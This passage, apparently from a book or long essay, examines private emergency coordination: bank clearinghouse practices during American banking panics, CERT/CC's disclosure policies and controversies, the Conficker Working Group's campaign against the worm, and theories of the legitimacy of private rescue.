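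Economists still disagree about whether suspension was a sensible way to protect the banks' remaining cash. Sprague thought it was unnecessary and usually made a panic worse. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in their later history of American money, considered it reasonable.

### Hiding the weak banks

In ordinary times each member of the New York Clearing House had to publish weekly figures for its loans, cash and deposits. In each of the panics Gorton and Tallman studied (1873, 1884, 1890, 1893 and 1907), the Clearing House stopped publishing figures for individual banks and gave only the total. This lasted a week in 1884 and from 22 September to 8 December in 1873. In the worst panics the Clearing House also kept secret which banks had borrowed certificates.

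Gorton and Tallman argue that this secrecy helped to end panics. Depositors knew that some banks were in trouble but not which ones. If they had seen each bank's figures, they would have run on the weakest bank, then the next weakest, and the members would have had to issue more and more certificates to keep those banks open. Because depositors saw only a total, they had to judge the banks as a group. The group looked stronger than its weakest members, partly because the members had jointly guaranteed the certificates.

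The Clearing House released some limited information about individual banks when it suited this purpose. If rumours threatened a bank, a committee examined its books and, if satisfied, announced that it was solvent without giving details. These announcements could leave out a lot. In November 1881, when there was no general panic, the committee calmed a run on Tradesmen's National Bank by certifying that it was "entirely sound". Five days later, the committee's minutes recorded that it had warned the bank's officers about weak assets and large loans to themselves, and that disaster would follow unless they reformed.

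During a suspension, brokers sold cash for certified cheques. The premium on cash peaked at about 5 percent in each of the three suspensions, meaning that $1.00 in cash cost about $1.05 in certified cheques. Gorton and Tallman use this premium to measure the remaining doubt about the Clearing House as a whole, since depositors could no longer compare one bank with another. In each case the premium fell to zero before the banks resumed cash payments, and the Clearing House published figures for individual banks again only a month or two after that.

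The order of events fits their explanation, but it does not prove that secrecy ended the panics. The Clearing House hid the figures in every panic, so there is no panic without secrecy to compare. The premium also reflected more than doubt about the banks, since an employer who had to pay wages in coin would have paid extra for cash even if he trusted them. Gorton and Tallman calculate that the premium at its height implied an 80 percent chance that the system would default, which seems too high because part of the premium came from this need for cash.

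Gold imports are another possible explanation. At a premium of 4 percent, a banker could sell $100,000 of gold from London for $104,000 in certified cheques, so importing it was very profitable. About $40 million arrived in the United States in August 1893. In the panic of 1907, the premium did not reach zero until January 1908, after more than $100 million of gold had come in. Gorton and Tallman include the gold in their explanation because its arrival showed that foreign lenders thought New York's banks were solvent. But it also gave the banks the cash that depositors had been asking for, and depositors might have calmed down for that reason alone.

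### Whether the members acted together

Cannon believed the members were public-spirited as a group. He wrote that until 1907, whenever any member needed certificates, almost all of them took some, even the strong banks. If so, taking certificates would have revealed nothing about a bank's health, and strong banks would have freed their own cash for others to use.

In *Close but not a Central Bank*, Moen and Tallman (2013) checked this against the loan committees' daily minutes, which list each bank's certificates.

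| Panic | Clearing House members | Members that took certificates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 60 | 32 | 53% |
| 1884 | 65 | 20 | 31% |
| 1890 | 66 | 24 | 36% |
| 1893 | 70 | 38 | 54% |
| 1907 | 56 | 31 | 55% |

The share of members taking certificates was the highest of the five in 1907, although Cannon thought that year was the exception because only about 60 percent took them. For 1907 the researchers also compared each bank's borrowing with its running balance at the daily clearing. Banks that had paid out the most on balance tended to have the most certificates. The correlation between balance and borrowing was −0.55 or −0.7, depending on the starting date. The researchers concluded that banks borrowed mainly to meet their own needs and found little evidence of a joint plan.

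The same two economists had earlier reached a much more favorable conclusion about 1907 in *Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort* (Tallman and Moen, 2007). They studied the city's six largest banks, which held nearly 80 percent of the deposits that other banks kept with New York's national banks. Together the six took $53 million in certificates, although their cash reserves fell by only about $27 million between August and early December, and their lending rose by more than $40 million over the same months. Tallman and Moen inferred that the six had deliberately borrowed more than they needed in order to support the whole market until gold arrived. Hanover National Bank, one of the six, took no certificates. Its president headed the committee that decided to issue them, and he may have wanted to avoid a conflict of interest.

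Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. The six banks took $53 million in loan certificates according to both papers. In 2007 Tallman and Moen compared this with the $74 million they had counted for national banks alone, so the six seemed to have taken more than 70 percent of the total. In 2013 they compared it with the $101 million issued to all members, which reduced the share to 53 percent. The six held just over half of all members' assets, so on the later figures they took certificates roughly in proportion to their size.

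The $27 million may also understate what the six banks needed. It is the difference between their reserves on two dates, and a good deal of gold had reached New York by the second, so their reserves could have been much lower in between. Even if the banks did borrow more than they needed, about a third of their lending was to stockbrokers, so they stood to lose heavily if the stock market collapsed. They could have been protecting themselves and the market at the same time.

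The other disagreement is about who was lending to whom. Gorton (1985), in *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States*, argued that in a panic the members became something like a single firm that insured deposits. Gorton and Tallman also describe the members as binding themselves into one institution. Hoag thinks the certificates were much closer to ordinary loans between banks. The Clearing House had no cash to lend and kept none of the interest, which went to the banks that accepted certificates in place of the cash they were owed. Hoag recognises that the comparison is not exact, because a bank can refuse to make an ordinary loan.

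In his view, the share of members taking certificates is a poor guide to how many were helping. In 1884 and 1893, about a quarter of the banks that took certificates held more than they had taken, so overall they were lending to other members.

Hoag tests the single-institution idea against the case of the Metropolitan National Bank, which borrowed more than $7 million in certificates in 1884 and went out of business that November. If the Clearing House had stood fully behind the certificates, it should have paid the holders promptly. Instead, it held the collateral, and the last certificates were not redeemed until September 1886. The collateral included a block of railway bonds, which it kept until at least September 1885 in the hope of a better price. Hoag found no record in the minutes of any levy on members to pay the holders in the meantime. He concludes that the members guaranteed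 only that holders would be paid eventually.

The dispute over Gorton's theory is about what the members had promised one another. If they had insured each other's deposits, a customer of a weak bank could have relied on the strong ones. A guarantee of only the certificates would have protected other banks, and helped customers only by making their bank more likely to stay open. The evidence favours Hoag. The members pooled their cash in 1873 and let a committee move it from strong banks to weak ones, but they never did so again. Sprague thought they stopped because the more careful banks felt they had subsidised the reckless ones.

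Gorton and Tallman's view still explains, as Hoag's does not, why the certified cheques passed from hand to hand as money even though the Clearing House had not explicitly guaranteed them. Depositors may have behaved as if the banks would back one another, whatever the members had actually signed.

### Supervision by rivals

Members gave up some independence in return for this support. An 1884 amendment gave New York's Clearing House Committee the power to examine any member and demand securities from it. In Chicago and St Louis, examiners could enter a bank without notice and ask for any book or paper. Members were therefore inspected by competitors who had their own money at stake. An examiner for the Minneapolis clearinghouse claimed this worked better than government inspection because he could see when one firm had borrowed heavily from several banks at once. He was comparing his own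 work with a rival's, but his reason is a good one.

The committee could do more than inspect banks. In October 1907, before it would help the Mercantile National Bank, one of the banks caught up in the copper speculation, it asked every director to resign, including some it considered well qualified. In New Orleans in 1893, a bank that took certificates could not make new loans until members had redeemed all the certificates. Expulsions were fairly common early on. Gorton counts two suspensions and six expulsions in the New York Clearing House's first six years.

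### Depositors and banks outside the club

Banks outside the clearinghouse could not borrow its certificates, so the trust companies had to turn to Morgan's syndicates in 1907. Many smaller banks cleared their cheques through a member and could lose that service overnight. In May 1893 the Seaboard National Bank told the National Bank of Deposit that it would no longer clear for it. The Clearing House Committee examined the National Bank of Deposit's assets for two hours and announced at nine that evening that the bank should go into liquidation, and that depositors would probably be paid in full. The committee sometimes helped outsiders. In 1873 it examined three state banks that were not members, found that damaging rumours about two of them were unfounded, and published the result.

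The members' own depositors bore much of the cost of suspension. Moen and Tallman note that the big New York banks kept sending cash to interior banks while refusing it to individuals. When the premium on cash was 4 percent, an employer who needed $10,000 in coin for wages had to give $10,400 in certified cheques. Nobody had asked the depositors to agree, although they gained if suspension kept their bank from failing.

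The secrecy also exposed customers to risks they could not see. In October 1907 the New Amsterdam National Bank told its customers that the Clearing House had examined it and found it solvent, and that this left it in "a singularly strong position". It closed the following January and went into receivership. Cash payments had resumed on 4 January, so customers had a few weeks to withdraw their money, but the examination had given them no reason to hurry.

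The certificates were very safe. Alexander Gilbert, the president of the Clearing House, said in 1908 that the association had issued them nine times, for a total of $260 million, without losing a dollar. Some holders waited a long time for their money, as the Metropolitan case shows. Gorton reports that some members could not repay in 1907, but the collateral seems to have covered what they owed.

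### Outside the law

Congress had taxed private banknotes out of existence in the 1860s, so any paper that banks issued to replace cash was legally suspect. Timberlake collects the opinions of the time. Barton Hepburn, who had supervised national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, thought the large certificates for settling debts between banks were legal but the small ones for the public were not. James Eckels, the Comptroller during the panic of 1893, called the certificates "due bills", meaning acknowledgements of debt, and a court agreed that they were not money. The economist Piatt Andrew described the cash substitutes used in 1907 as paper money issued "without the sanction of law".

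Certificates for the public spread furthest in the South. In Birmingham in 1893, the banks first printed them in amounts from $5 to $1,000. Customers used them to buy small items and got real cash as change. Shopkeepers complained, so the association printed certificates for as little as 25 cents. Elsewhere in the South, banks issued "clearing-house certificates" in towns that had no clearinghouse. A clearinghouse in Willacoochee, Georgia, had only one member bank, so only that bank could have guaranteed its certificates.

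Suspension was more plainly illegal, since a bank that refused cash was breaking its contract with its depositors. Regulators could take over a bank that did this, but they often chose not to act when all the banks in a city did it together, because closing them all would have been worse. Hepburn wrote that the government "wisely forbore to prosecute" over the small certificates. The clearinghouses therefore relied on public officials almost as much as Morgan did, although they needed the officials to do nothing. They had no assurance of this beforehand, and officials tolerated the banks' actions only as long as most people thought the banks were helping.

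Some supporters of clearinghouses wanted them to have a firmer legal basis. In 1899 Gilman, in *Federal Clearing Houses*, asked Congress to incorporate them under federal law, which would put them under government supervision and prevent "arbitrary action". Cannon also favoured incorporation but wanted the clearinghouses to keep control of the lending. In 1908 Congress took the more limited step of providing for an emergency currency, and five years later it created the Federal Reserve.

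Timberlake thinks this was a mistake. He argues that the panics came largely from bad banking laws, such as fixed reserve requirements that made banks afraid to use their cash, and that Congress should have repealed those laws and legalised the certificates. He may be right about the reserve rules, but legal certificates would still have been available only to clearinghouse members, and the trust companies of 1907 had declined to join.

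## Computer emergency response teams and the campaign against the Conficker worm

Bank clearinghouses could punish a member by shutting it out of the daily clearing. Nobody has had comparable power over the organisations that run computer networks. By the end of 1988 the Internet linked more than 500 networks, most of them at universities and US government agencies. No agency was responsible for the whole Internet, and each site handled the security of its own machines.

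### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that exploited two flaws in widely used Unix software and guessed weak passwords. It copied itself repeatedly onto the same machines until they had little capacity left for anything else. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a review of the response by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, repeats the usual estimate of up to 6,000 infected computers, about a tenth of those connected. That figure is shaky because it reportedly began as an estimate that 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had the worm, which somebody then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated between 1,000 and 3,000.

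University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days, but the response was disorderly. People who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the instructions for removing it. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting recommendations about repairs and had no Unix expert on site to judge which to follow. More than a month later, several software companies had still not supplied a repair. One company told GAO that it would have to prepare about twelve versions of each repair for its machines, and that distribution could cost millions of dollars.

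Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015) reports that William Scherlis of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" in a memo to the agency's head. On 14 November DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, who headed the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to set up the team there. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team in December. It reasoned that no single organisation could employ enough experts to deal with every kind of computer, so the team would put outside experts in touch with one another, with affected users and with the authorities.

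The Pittsburgh office, later called the CERT Coordination Center or CERT/CC, began with five people and more than 100 specialists on call. It could recommend a repair but could not require one, and its staff knew they would have to earn credibility before anyone acted on their advice. GAO did not think this was enough and wanted the President's science adviser to organise a group of agencies to set security policy for the whole Internet.

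CERT/CC only partly fits the common description of this system as industry-led. A government agency created and funded it, and DARPA's announcement required its responses to follow DARPA's policies. DARPA expected to pay for three to five years, until users valued the service enough to support it in other ways. The institute that houses CERT/CC is a federally funded research centre, and the Defense Department was still funding it in 2017, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017). However, the government gave CERT/CC no power to give orders. The companies that write the software still decide whether to repair it, so industry does lead that part of the work.

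### Company teams, sector centres and FIRST

Many software and equipment makers also have their own product security incident response teams, which receive reports of flaws in their products, assess them and publish warnings. The network security equipment maker SonicWall (2018) describes a team that does this through a public website. Such a team knows the product better than outsiders do, but it works for the company that its warnings might embarrass.

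In 1998 a directive from President Clinton encouraged critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, each serving a whole sector. Internet News' *Tech Companies Form Internet Security Center* describes the IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology, whose members include direct competitors. A member that discovers a threat sends a detailed warning to the others, and all of them are bound to strict confidentiality. At the start, the members had not decided how much to tell the government or other industries. Weld Pond, a research manager at the security firm @stake, criticised the centre for wanting to keep the problems it discussed quiet. Members need confidentiality because a company will not describe its own weaknesses to rivals who might publicise them, but it also means that outsiders learn only what the members decide to release.

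Response teams in different countries had trouble working together, partly because of time zones and language. The Wank worm exposed these difficulties in October 1989, and FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, says they led to its founding in 1990. By 2026, according to SecurityBrief UK, FIRST had more than 837 member teams in 115 countries. They include government, university and corporate teams, so FIRST is also only partly an industry body. It admits members much as a clearinghouse did. To join, SonicWall needed nominations from two members, an inspection of its premises and approval by a vote of FIRST's board.

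Companies have also tried to write the rules for reporting flaws. Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec and eight other firms founded the Organization for Internet Safety in 2002 to do this, according to Internet News' *New Industry Group to Pen Bug-Reporting Standards* (2002). The founders were software makers and security firms, and none represented the ordinary users whose safety the rules would affect.

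### From a reported flaw to a public warning

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker (the vendor) first and the public later. CERT/CC publishes the steps of its procedure. The dates below show how the procedure would run in an invented case.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A researcher reports a flaw in a file-transfer program. CERT/CC's staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. |
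| 3 March | They contact the vendor, and a 45-day period of secrecy begins. |
| March and early April | The vendor writes a repair, and CERT/CC can help to test it. They privately warn other companies whose products contain the same code. |
| 3–10 April | CERT/CC sends a draft of its warning to the vendor and the researcher for comment. |
| 17 April | CERT/CC publishes the warning, usually together with the repair. The flaw receives an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, known as CVE. |

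The initial check eliminates many reports. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, told Government Technology that many supposed discoveries were flaws somebody had already described or misread test results. CERT/CC may also decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time.

The 45-day wait before publication is a default. CERT/CC is likely to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and to allow longer if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. If a vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to alert other affected companies, and publishes anyway. CERT/CC has the final say only over its own warnings, and the researcher who reported the flaw may publish at any time.

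### Why vendors comply

CERT/CC gets most of its leverage from its disclosure deadline. Its policy, in effect from 9 October 2000, commits it to publish a flaw after 45 days whether or not a fix exists (CERT/CC, 2000). If a vendor does nothing, both its customers and attackers will then know about the flaw.

This threat is easier to believe than the coordinator's bluff in the five-firm example, since publishing does CERT/CC little harm and it has announced the date in advance. The harm falls on people who use the unrepaired software, and it can be serious. In October 1988 the University of California, Berkeley, released a repair for a flaw in a file-transfer program, which revealed the flaw before other vendors of the program had issued their own repairs. In November and December intruders used the flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the research organisation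 Mitre. A vendor might therefore hope that CERT/CC will hesitate for the users' sake, and the policy leaves room for negotiation.

Vendors also have reason to prefer CERT/CC to the alternatives. In 2000 the security firm SecurityFocus published flaws immediately, often with working attack code, while it was still trying to reach the vendor. Its technology chief, Elias Levy, defended this by saying that most vendors repair flaws only under pressure. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* similarly says that researchers who have no responsible way to publish often feel forced to go public to coerce the vendor. CERT/CC's deadline gives vendors 45 days before publication, which an angry researcher would not. Vendors can also comment on the draft warning, and CERT/CC adds their statements to it even when the vendors disagree with the warning.

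This pressure should work best on vendors with customers to lose, and less well on vendors that have gone out of business or that sell through intermediaries and do not know who their users are. It also does not make users install the repair. In 1988 Mitre had installed Berkeley's repair on many of its computers, but not on the one the intruders entered.

Governments have mostly encouraged the procedure. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). The National Security Agency and partners from Japan, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands helped write it.

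### Paid early warnings

During the 45 days, anyone who knows about a flaw can protect their own systems or attack other people's, so it matters whom CERT/CC tells. In April 2001 it joined the Electronic Industries Alliance, a trade association, in launching the Internet Security Alliance, whose members would receive its warnings early. The State Department's International Information Programs reprinted the announcement. According to *Cashing in on Vaporware*, a critic's essay, members would pay $2,500 to $70,000 a year, depending on their revenue, for warnings that generally came 45 days before the public ones. The essay adds that the Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, already received such warnings.

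Linux Today's *CERT defends vulnerability info restrictions* reported that CERT/CC defended itself by saying it would not collect the money directly. That makes little difference, because the alliance helped sponsor CERT/CC's work.

CERT/CC lost at least one important source because of this arrangement. After the security firm NGSS reported several flaws, a vendor told it that government departments were asking about them before any repair was available. Internet News' *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT* quotes Litchfield of NGSS, who said the firm had not known that CERT/CC shared its reports with "people who pay for that privilege". NGSS vowed to send no more reports until CERT/CC signed an agreement not to pass them to paying sponsors. CERT/CC's manager, Jeff Carpenter, replied in Internet News' *Secunia Moves to Displace CERT, SecurityFocus* that the practice was public knowledge.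 CERT/CC's written policy allowed early warnings to anyone who could contribute to the solution and had a trusted relationship with CERT/CC.

Carpenter was right about the policy, but a company's subscription is poor evidence that it can help repair a flaw. A bank that learns of a flaw early can protect itself, but it usually can't rewrite the vendor's software. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a leak would do the most harm to people who didn't pay. CERT/CC's current policy still lists sponsors among those who may receive early notice.

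### The Tor research of 2014

Another dispute concerned how CERT's own researchers handled a flaw. Tor is a free network that hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers. Two researchers from the institute's CERT division were due to give a talk on unmasking Tor users cheaply at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014. In July the organisers cancelled the talk because Carnegie Mellon's lawyers said the university had not approved the material for release. Days later the Tor Project, the non-profit group that maintains the network, announced that somebody had been running an attack of this kind on its users from late January until early July. Its developers had spent months asking the researchers for details and had received only hints.

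In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying the university at least $1 million for the results. The FBI called this inaccurate, and the university implied that it had merely obeyed a subpoena. In a drug case in February 2016, a federal judge in Seattle confirmed that the Software Engineering Institute had done the research with Defense Department money and that investigators had obtained the data by subpoena.

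The payment remains unproved, and any American university could have received a subpoena, whoever paid for its research. CERT/CC's treatment of Tor is harder to excuse. Tor's developers were in the position of a vendor, and CERT/CC promises to forward reported flaws to vendors as soon as is practical. Strictly, that promise covers flaws that outsiders report, and CERT's own staff had found this one, but researchers deciding whether to trust CERT/CC with a discovery may not have cared much about the distinction.

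### The CVE funding scare of 2025

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that vendors' warnings, researchers' articles and scanning tools can all refer to the same flaw. Companies around the world rely on the catalogue and could not quickly replace it, so it is systemically important even though it is cheap to run. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, has managed the catalogue since 1999 with federal money.

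On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE catalogue's board that its contract to run the catalogue would expire the next day. At the last moment, CISA extended the contract for eleven months. Some board members had meanwhile announced a CVE Foundation, intended to end the catalogue's dependence on a single government.

That dependence continues. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* still names MITRE as the secretariat and CISA as the sponsor. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). By August, officials were warning Congress against rules that would limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

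CISA has also tried to improve the entries as their number surges. In September it published a plan, but Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical because the plan did not address problems with the identifiers for affected software and CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to judge progress. In November O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, considered what CISA's new framework for the programme would mean for businesses. Putting CISA's role into law might make the funding steadier, but companies in other countries would still depend on decisions in Washington.

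### How the Conficker worm took orders

The Conficker campaign was much more loosely organised than CERT/CC and had no permanent central body. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 23 October 2008. About a month later the worm appeared and began infecting computers whose owners had not installed the patch. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. Nearly all estimates of the number of infected computers were above five million, and the highest was 15 million. The worm infected computers at the British defence ministry and in the French and German armed forces.

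The fullest account of the campaign is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. It is based on interviews with 15 members of the group that fought the worm, and members reviewed the draft. Those interviewed were frank about their mistakes, but the firm did not interview anyone from the registries that refused to help or any owners of infected computers.

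Each day, all infected computers calculated the same list of 250 internet addresses and tried to contact them for new instructions from the worm's author. The author could run the same calculation and needed to register only one address to reach the machines, so the defenders had to secure all 250 every day. Registering an address did not let the defenders control the worm, because the worm accepted only instructions that carried the author's cryptographic signature.

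As the defenders caught up, the author released new versions.

| Version | First seen | Addresses generated per day | Domain endings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5, including .com and .org |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8, including China's .cn |
| C | late February 2009, seeking addresses from 1 April | 50,000 | 110 or 116 (accounts differ) |

Under version C, each infected computer tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses. If it picked them at random, an address controlled by the worm's author would reach about 1 percent of the machines that day, and one such address a day for 30 days would reach about 26 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). One missed address therefore did far less harm under C than under A or B, where every infected machine tried the whole list. But C's list was 200 times as long and involved more than 100 national registries, which manage endings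 such as .cn. Some defenders suspected that the long list was a decoy. Version C could also pass updates directly between infected computers, without using any address.

### Who paid for the blocking

The security firm FireEye had already tried this method in November 2008 against Srizbi, another network of infected computers, by registering the addresses the network was going to use. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and the criminals regained control.

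The defence against Conficker began in much the same way. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written by a technologist at ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, describes how a small firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense. This was a free-rider problem, since everyone who used the internet benefited and one firm paid. On 28 January 2009 the firm asked ICANN for help. Symantec, Kaspersky, Microsoft and the registrar eNom contributed some money, but Neustar, which ran the .biz ending, judged the method "fundamentally unsustainable".

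Nobody had to raise a large fund, because ICANN waived the fee it charges on each registration and most of the companies that registered the addresses also charged nothing. ICANN had never been asked to waive its fee before. Registries and volunteers still had to do the work, many of the volunteers on nights and weekends.

### Members of the working group

The main participants met on 3 February 2009 in Atlanta, at a conference on threats to the address system. They included ICANN, Microsoft, several security researchers, an FBI agent, and the registry companies Verisign, Afilias and Neustar, which were essential because they ran the five domain endings that version A used. Microsoft announced the Conficker Working Group on 12 February and offered a reward of $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

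The group eventually listed 30 member organisations, among them Cisco, Facebook, Kaspersky, McAfee, Symantec, Georgia Tech and the IT-ISAC. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions or keep secrets, and some feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group therefore split into six subgroups. About a dozen people, largely self-selected, made the main decisions by consensus. T. J. Campana of Microsoft led them at first and Rodney Joffe of Neustar later, but neither could give orders. One member said that "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

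The group had no budget. Members supplied their own staff, and most had joined because they already knew somebody in it. This gave them reason to trust one another, but it also left people out by accident. A researcher who joined more than a month late recalled that "nobody invited us".

### The daily work

Analysts had reverse-engineered the worm and could reproduce its calculation, so they knew each day's addresses in advance. They sent the lists to the registries, which registered the addresses or blocked them. The defenders pointed many of these addresses at their own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded every infected computer that tried to connect. Georgia Tech stored the records because competing firms regarded it as neutral. Some security companies would have liked to use the data to sell clean-up services, and criminals could have used it to find vulnerable machines.

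Some addresses on the lists already had owners. Members investigated each owner, and if they could not confirm that a site was legitimate, the registry shut it down. The group also shut down sites spreading other harmful software. The list for 13 March 2009 included an address belonging to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it beforehand so that millions of infected computers would not swamp its website. The group wrongly closed a few legitimate sites and restored them promptly.

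The Rendon Group describes these closures as essential and the error rate as surprisingly low. That may be right, but the assessment relies on the members' account. A private group with no legal mandate was deciding which websites to switch off, and an owner who objected could appeal only to that same group.

### Countries and governments

China responded quickly to version B. The .cn registry, which has close ties to the government, agreed to block the addresses after a short delay for a public holiday. According to some analysts, it took over addresses that already had owners without first investigating them, which most countries could not have done without protest. It kept its own sinkhole data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused friction in the group.

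Version C was much harder. The group had less than three weeks to bring in more than 100 countries before 1 April, and ICANN had never coordinated an emergency with all the national registries. It sent each of them a briefing and a tailored list of addresses, but some of its contact details were wrong. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. A few said that blocking the addresses would break their national law, and some would not act without a court order, which would be of little use if it took even a day because the list changed daily. Most registries still cooperated. Afilias helped because it already managed the domain endings of about a dozen countries, including India and Belize.

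The US government played a small part. One member described its role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That is slightly unfair, because the group relied on an analysis of the worm that the government had paid SRI International, a research institute, to do. CERT/CC's staff had also asked Neustar early on to help contain the worm. But US-CERT, the government's own response team, did not join the mailing list until mid-March. Police agencies from several countries followed the discussion without formally contributing. Several members complained that the government received information but shared none, and that officials had presented their research word for word in classified briefings without credit.

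Members disagreed about what they wanted instead. Some thought fighting worms was the government's job, while others thought companies did it better. Several argued that American leadership would have made it harder to win over other countries. Nearly all wanted more from the police, because only an arrest could end the threat for good.

### What the campaign achieved

The group's main aim was to keep the author from giving the infected computers new instructions. On 10 and 17 March it failed to block two addresses through human error (elsewhere the Rendon Group says three), and nearly a million computers updated themselves from the earlier versions to version C. When version C began seeking addresses on 1 April, the group had blocked them and nothing happened. About a week later the author used the direct links between infected computers to install a program that sent spam and sold fake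 anti-virus software. The program removed itself on 3 May.

Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed counted this as a success. That is fair for versions A and B, since apart from the March errors their millions of machines received no known instructions. It is doubtful for version C, because the worm's author reached those computers by a route that blocking addresses could not close. He seems to have done little with them, but he may have chosen not to do more. The Rendon Group itself thought he had not tried his hardest, perhaps because of all the attention, so it is hard to say how much damage the campaign prevented.

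The Conficker Working Group's efforts to clean up infected computers failed. A year after the worm's first release, between five and thirteen million machines still carried version A or B, and the number was not falling, though the number of internet addresses with version C infections had fallen from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Members could warn internet providers and publish tools, but they had no power to repair a stranger's machine, and many infected computers ran pirated copies of Windows whose owners rarely updated them. Nobody has publicly identified the worm's author, and several members regarded this as a failure of law enforcement.

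The campaign also drew skilled people away from other work. When members were asked whether they could have handled two such threats at once, one said they would have found a way and another said there was no chance. A third thought two such threats had already come at once, and that Zeus, a program that stole banking details, "got so big" because everyone was working on Conficker. Members thought two to five paid staff would have relieved the volunteers and might have prevented some of the mistakes.

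Nearly all the national registries agreed to keep blocking until the end of 2009, but some later told the group that they would stop blocking version C's addresses. They complained about the time it took and their uncertain legal position. ICANN has since created a formal procedure that lets registries for general endings such as .com ask to be excused from their contracts in an emergency. The procedure does not cover national registries, and ICANN cannot require a country to take part.

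## When private emergency action is legitimate

The Conficker Working Group shut down websites, and bank clearinghouses helped member banks withhold depositors' cash. No law had put either in charge. Their members mostly thought they were doing good, but that does not settle whether they had the right to act.

### The right to decide and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes normative legitimacy, the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, the widespread belief in that right. It defines ruling to include making rules and penalizing violations. Perkins's remark that Morgan succeeded "because people believed in him" is evidence only of belief, probably in his competence more than in his right to decide.

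Belief in legitimacy still has practical value. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse*, argues that governments need it because securing obedience through threats and rewards alone is wasteful. People will want a stronger justification for larger sacrifices. Private coordinators have less power to threaten, so they should depend more on this belief. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observes that self-governing associations either rely on voluntary compliance or fall back on the state's laws and courts.

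A right to rule is also more than permission to act. Buchanan and Keohane think that people subject to a legitimate institution have some reason to follow its rules, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. A club member who has agreed to the rules has such a reason. A passer-by may wave down traffic in front of a collapsed bridge, but drivers should stop because the bridge is down, and they could ignore her if it weren't. An emergency can give a private person permission to act much more easily than it can give anyone a right to rule.

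### Consent, procedure and results

Scharpf's 1998 paper divides the arguments for democratic legitimacy into two types. Input-oriented arguments hold that people should accept a decision because they took part in making it. Output-oriented arguments hold that people should accept a decision because it serves their common interest and solves problems they could not solve separately. Output in this sense includes protection against self-serving leaders. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output, which covers competence, openness and accountability.

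Both were writing about governments that have citizens and elections. Private coordinators have neither, and consent is usually their weakest point. Scharpf notes that consent is a well-established basis for legitimacy, citing a Roman maxim that someone who has consented cannot claim damages, but that seeking it can prevent any effective solution. Consent can also be less than voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak state freely consents to World Trade Organization rules when staying out would harm it so much. The trust company presidents who accepted Morgan's ultimatum were in a similar position.

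Schmidt argues that fair procedure cannot make up for bad results or minimal participation, but that a corrupt, biased or incompetent process damages public trust however good the results are. In an earlier version, Schmidt (2010) also says that people accept national expert bodies partly because elected politicians created them and can overrule them. Elected politicians do not create private coordinators, although officials can sometimes stop them.

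Buchanan and Keohane judge an institution's legitimacy by three criteria: it must not persist in serious injustices, such as violating basic human rights; no feasible alternative should provide significantly greater benefits; and its conduct should match its stated goals and procedures. An institution that fails one or two of these may still be legitimate if there is no workable alternative, if going without it would be bad enough, and if it is able and willing to correct its failings. They were writing about international bodies, but this exception comes close to the usual defence of private rescue.

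### The emergency argument

The defence has five premises:

1. Grave harm is near.
2. No public body can act in time.
3. This actor can prevent the harm, or much of it.
4. The action imposes no unjustified cost on other people.
5. The actor will give up the power afterwards and account for how it used it.

So the actor may act.

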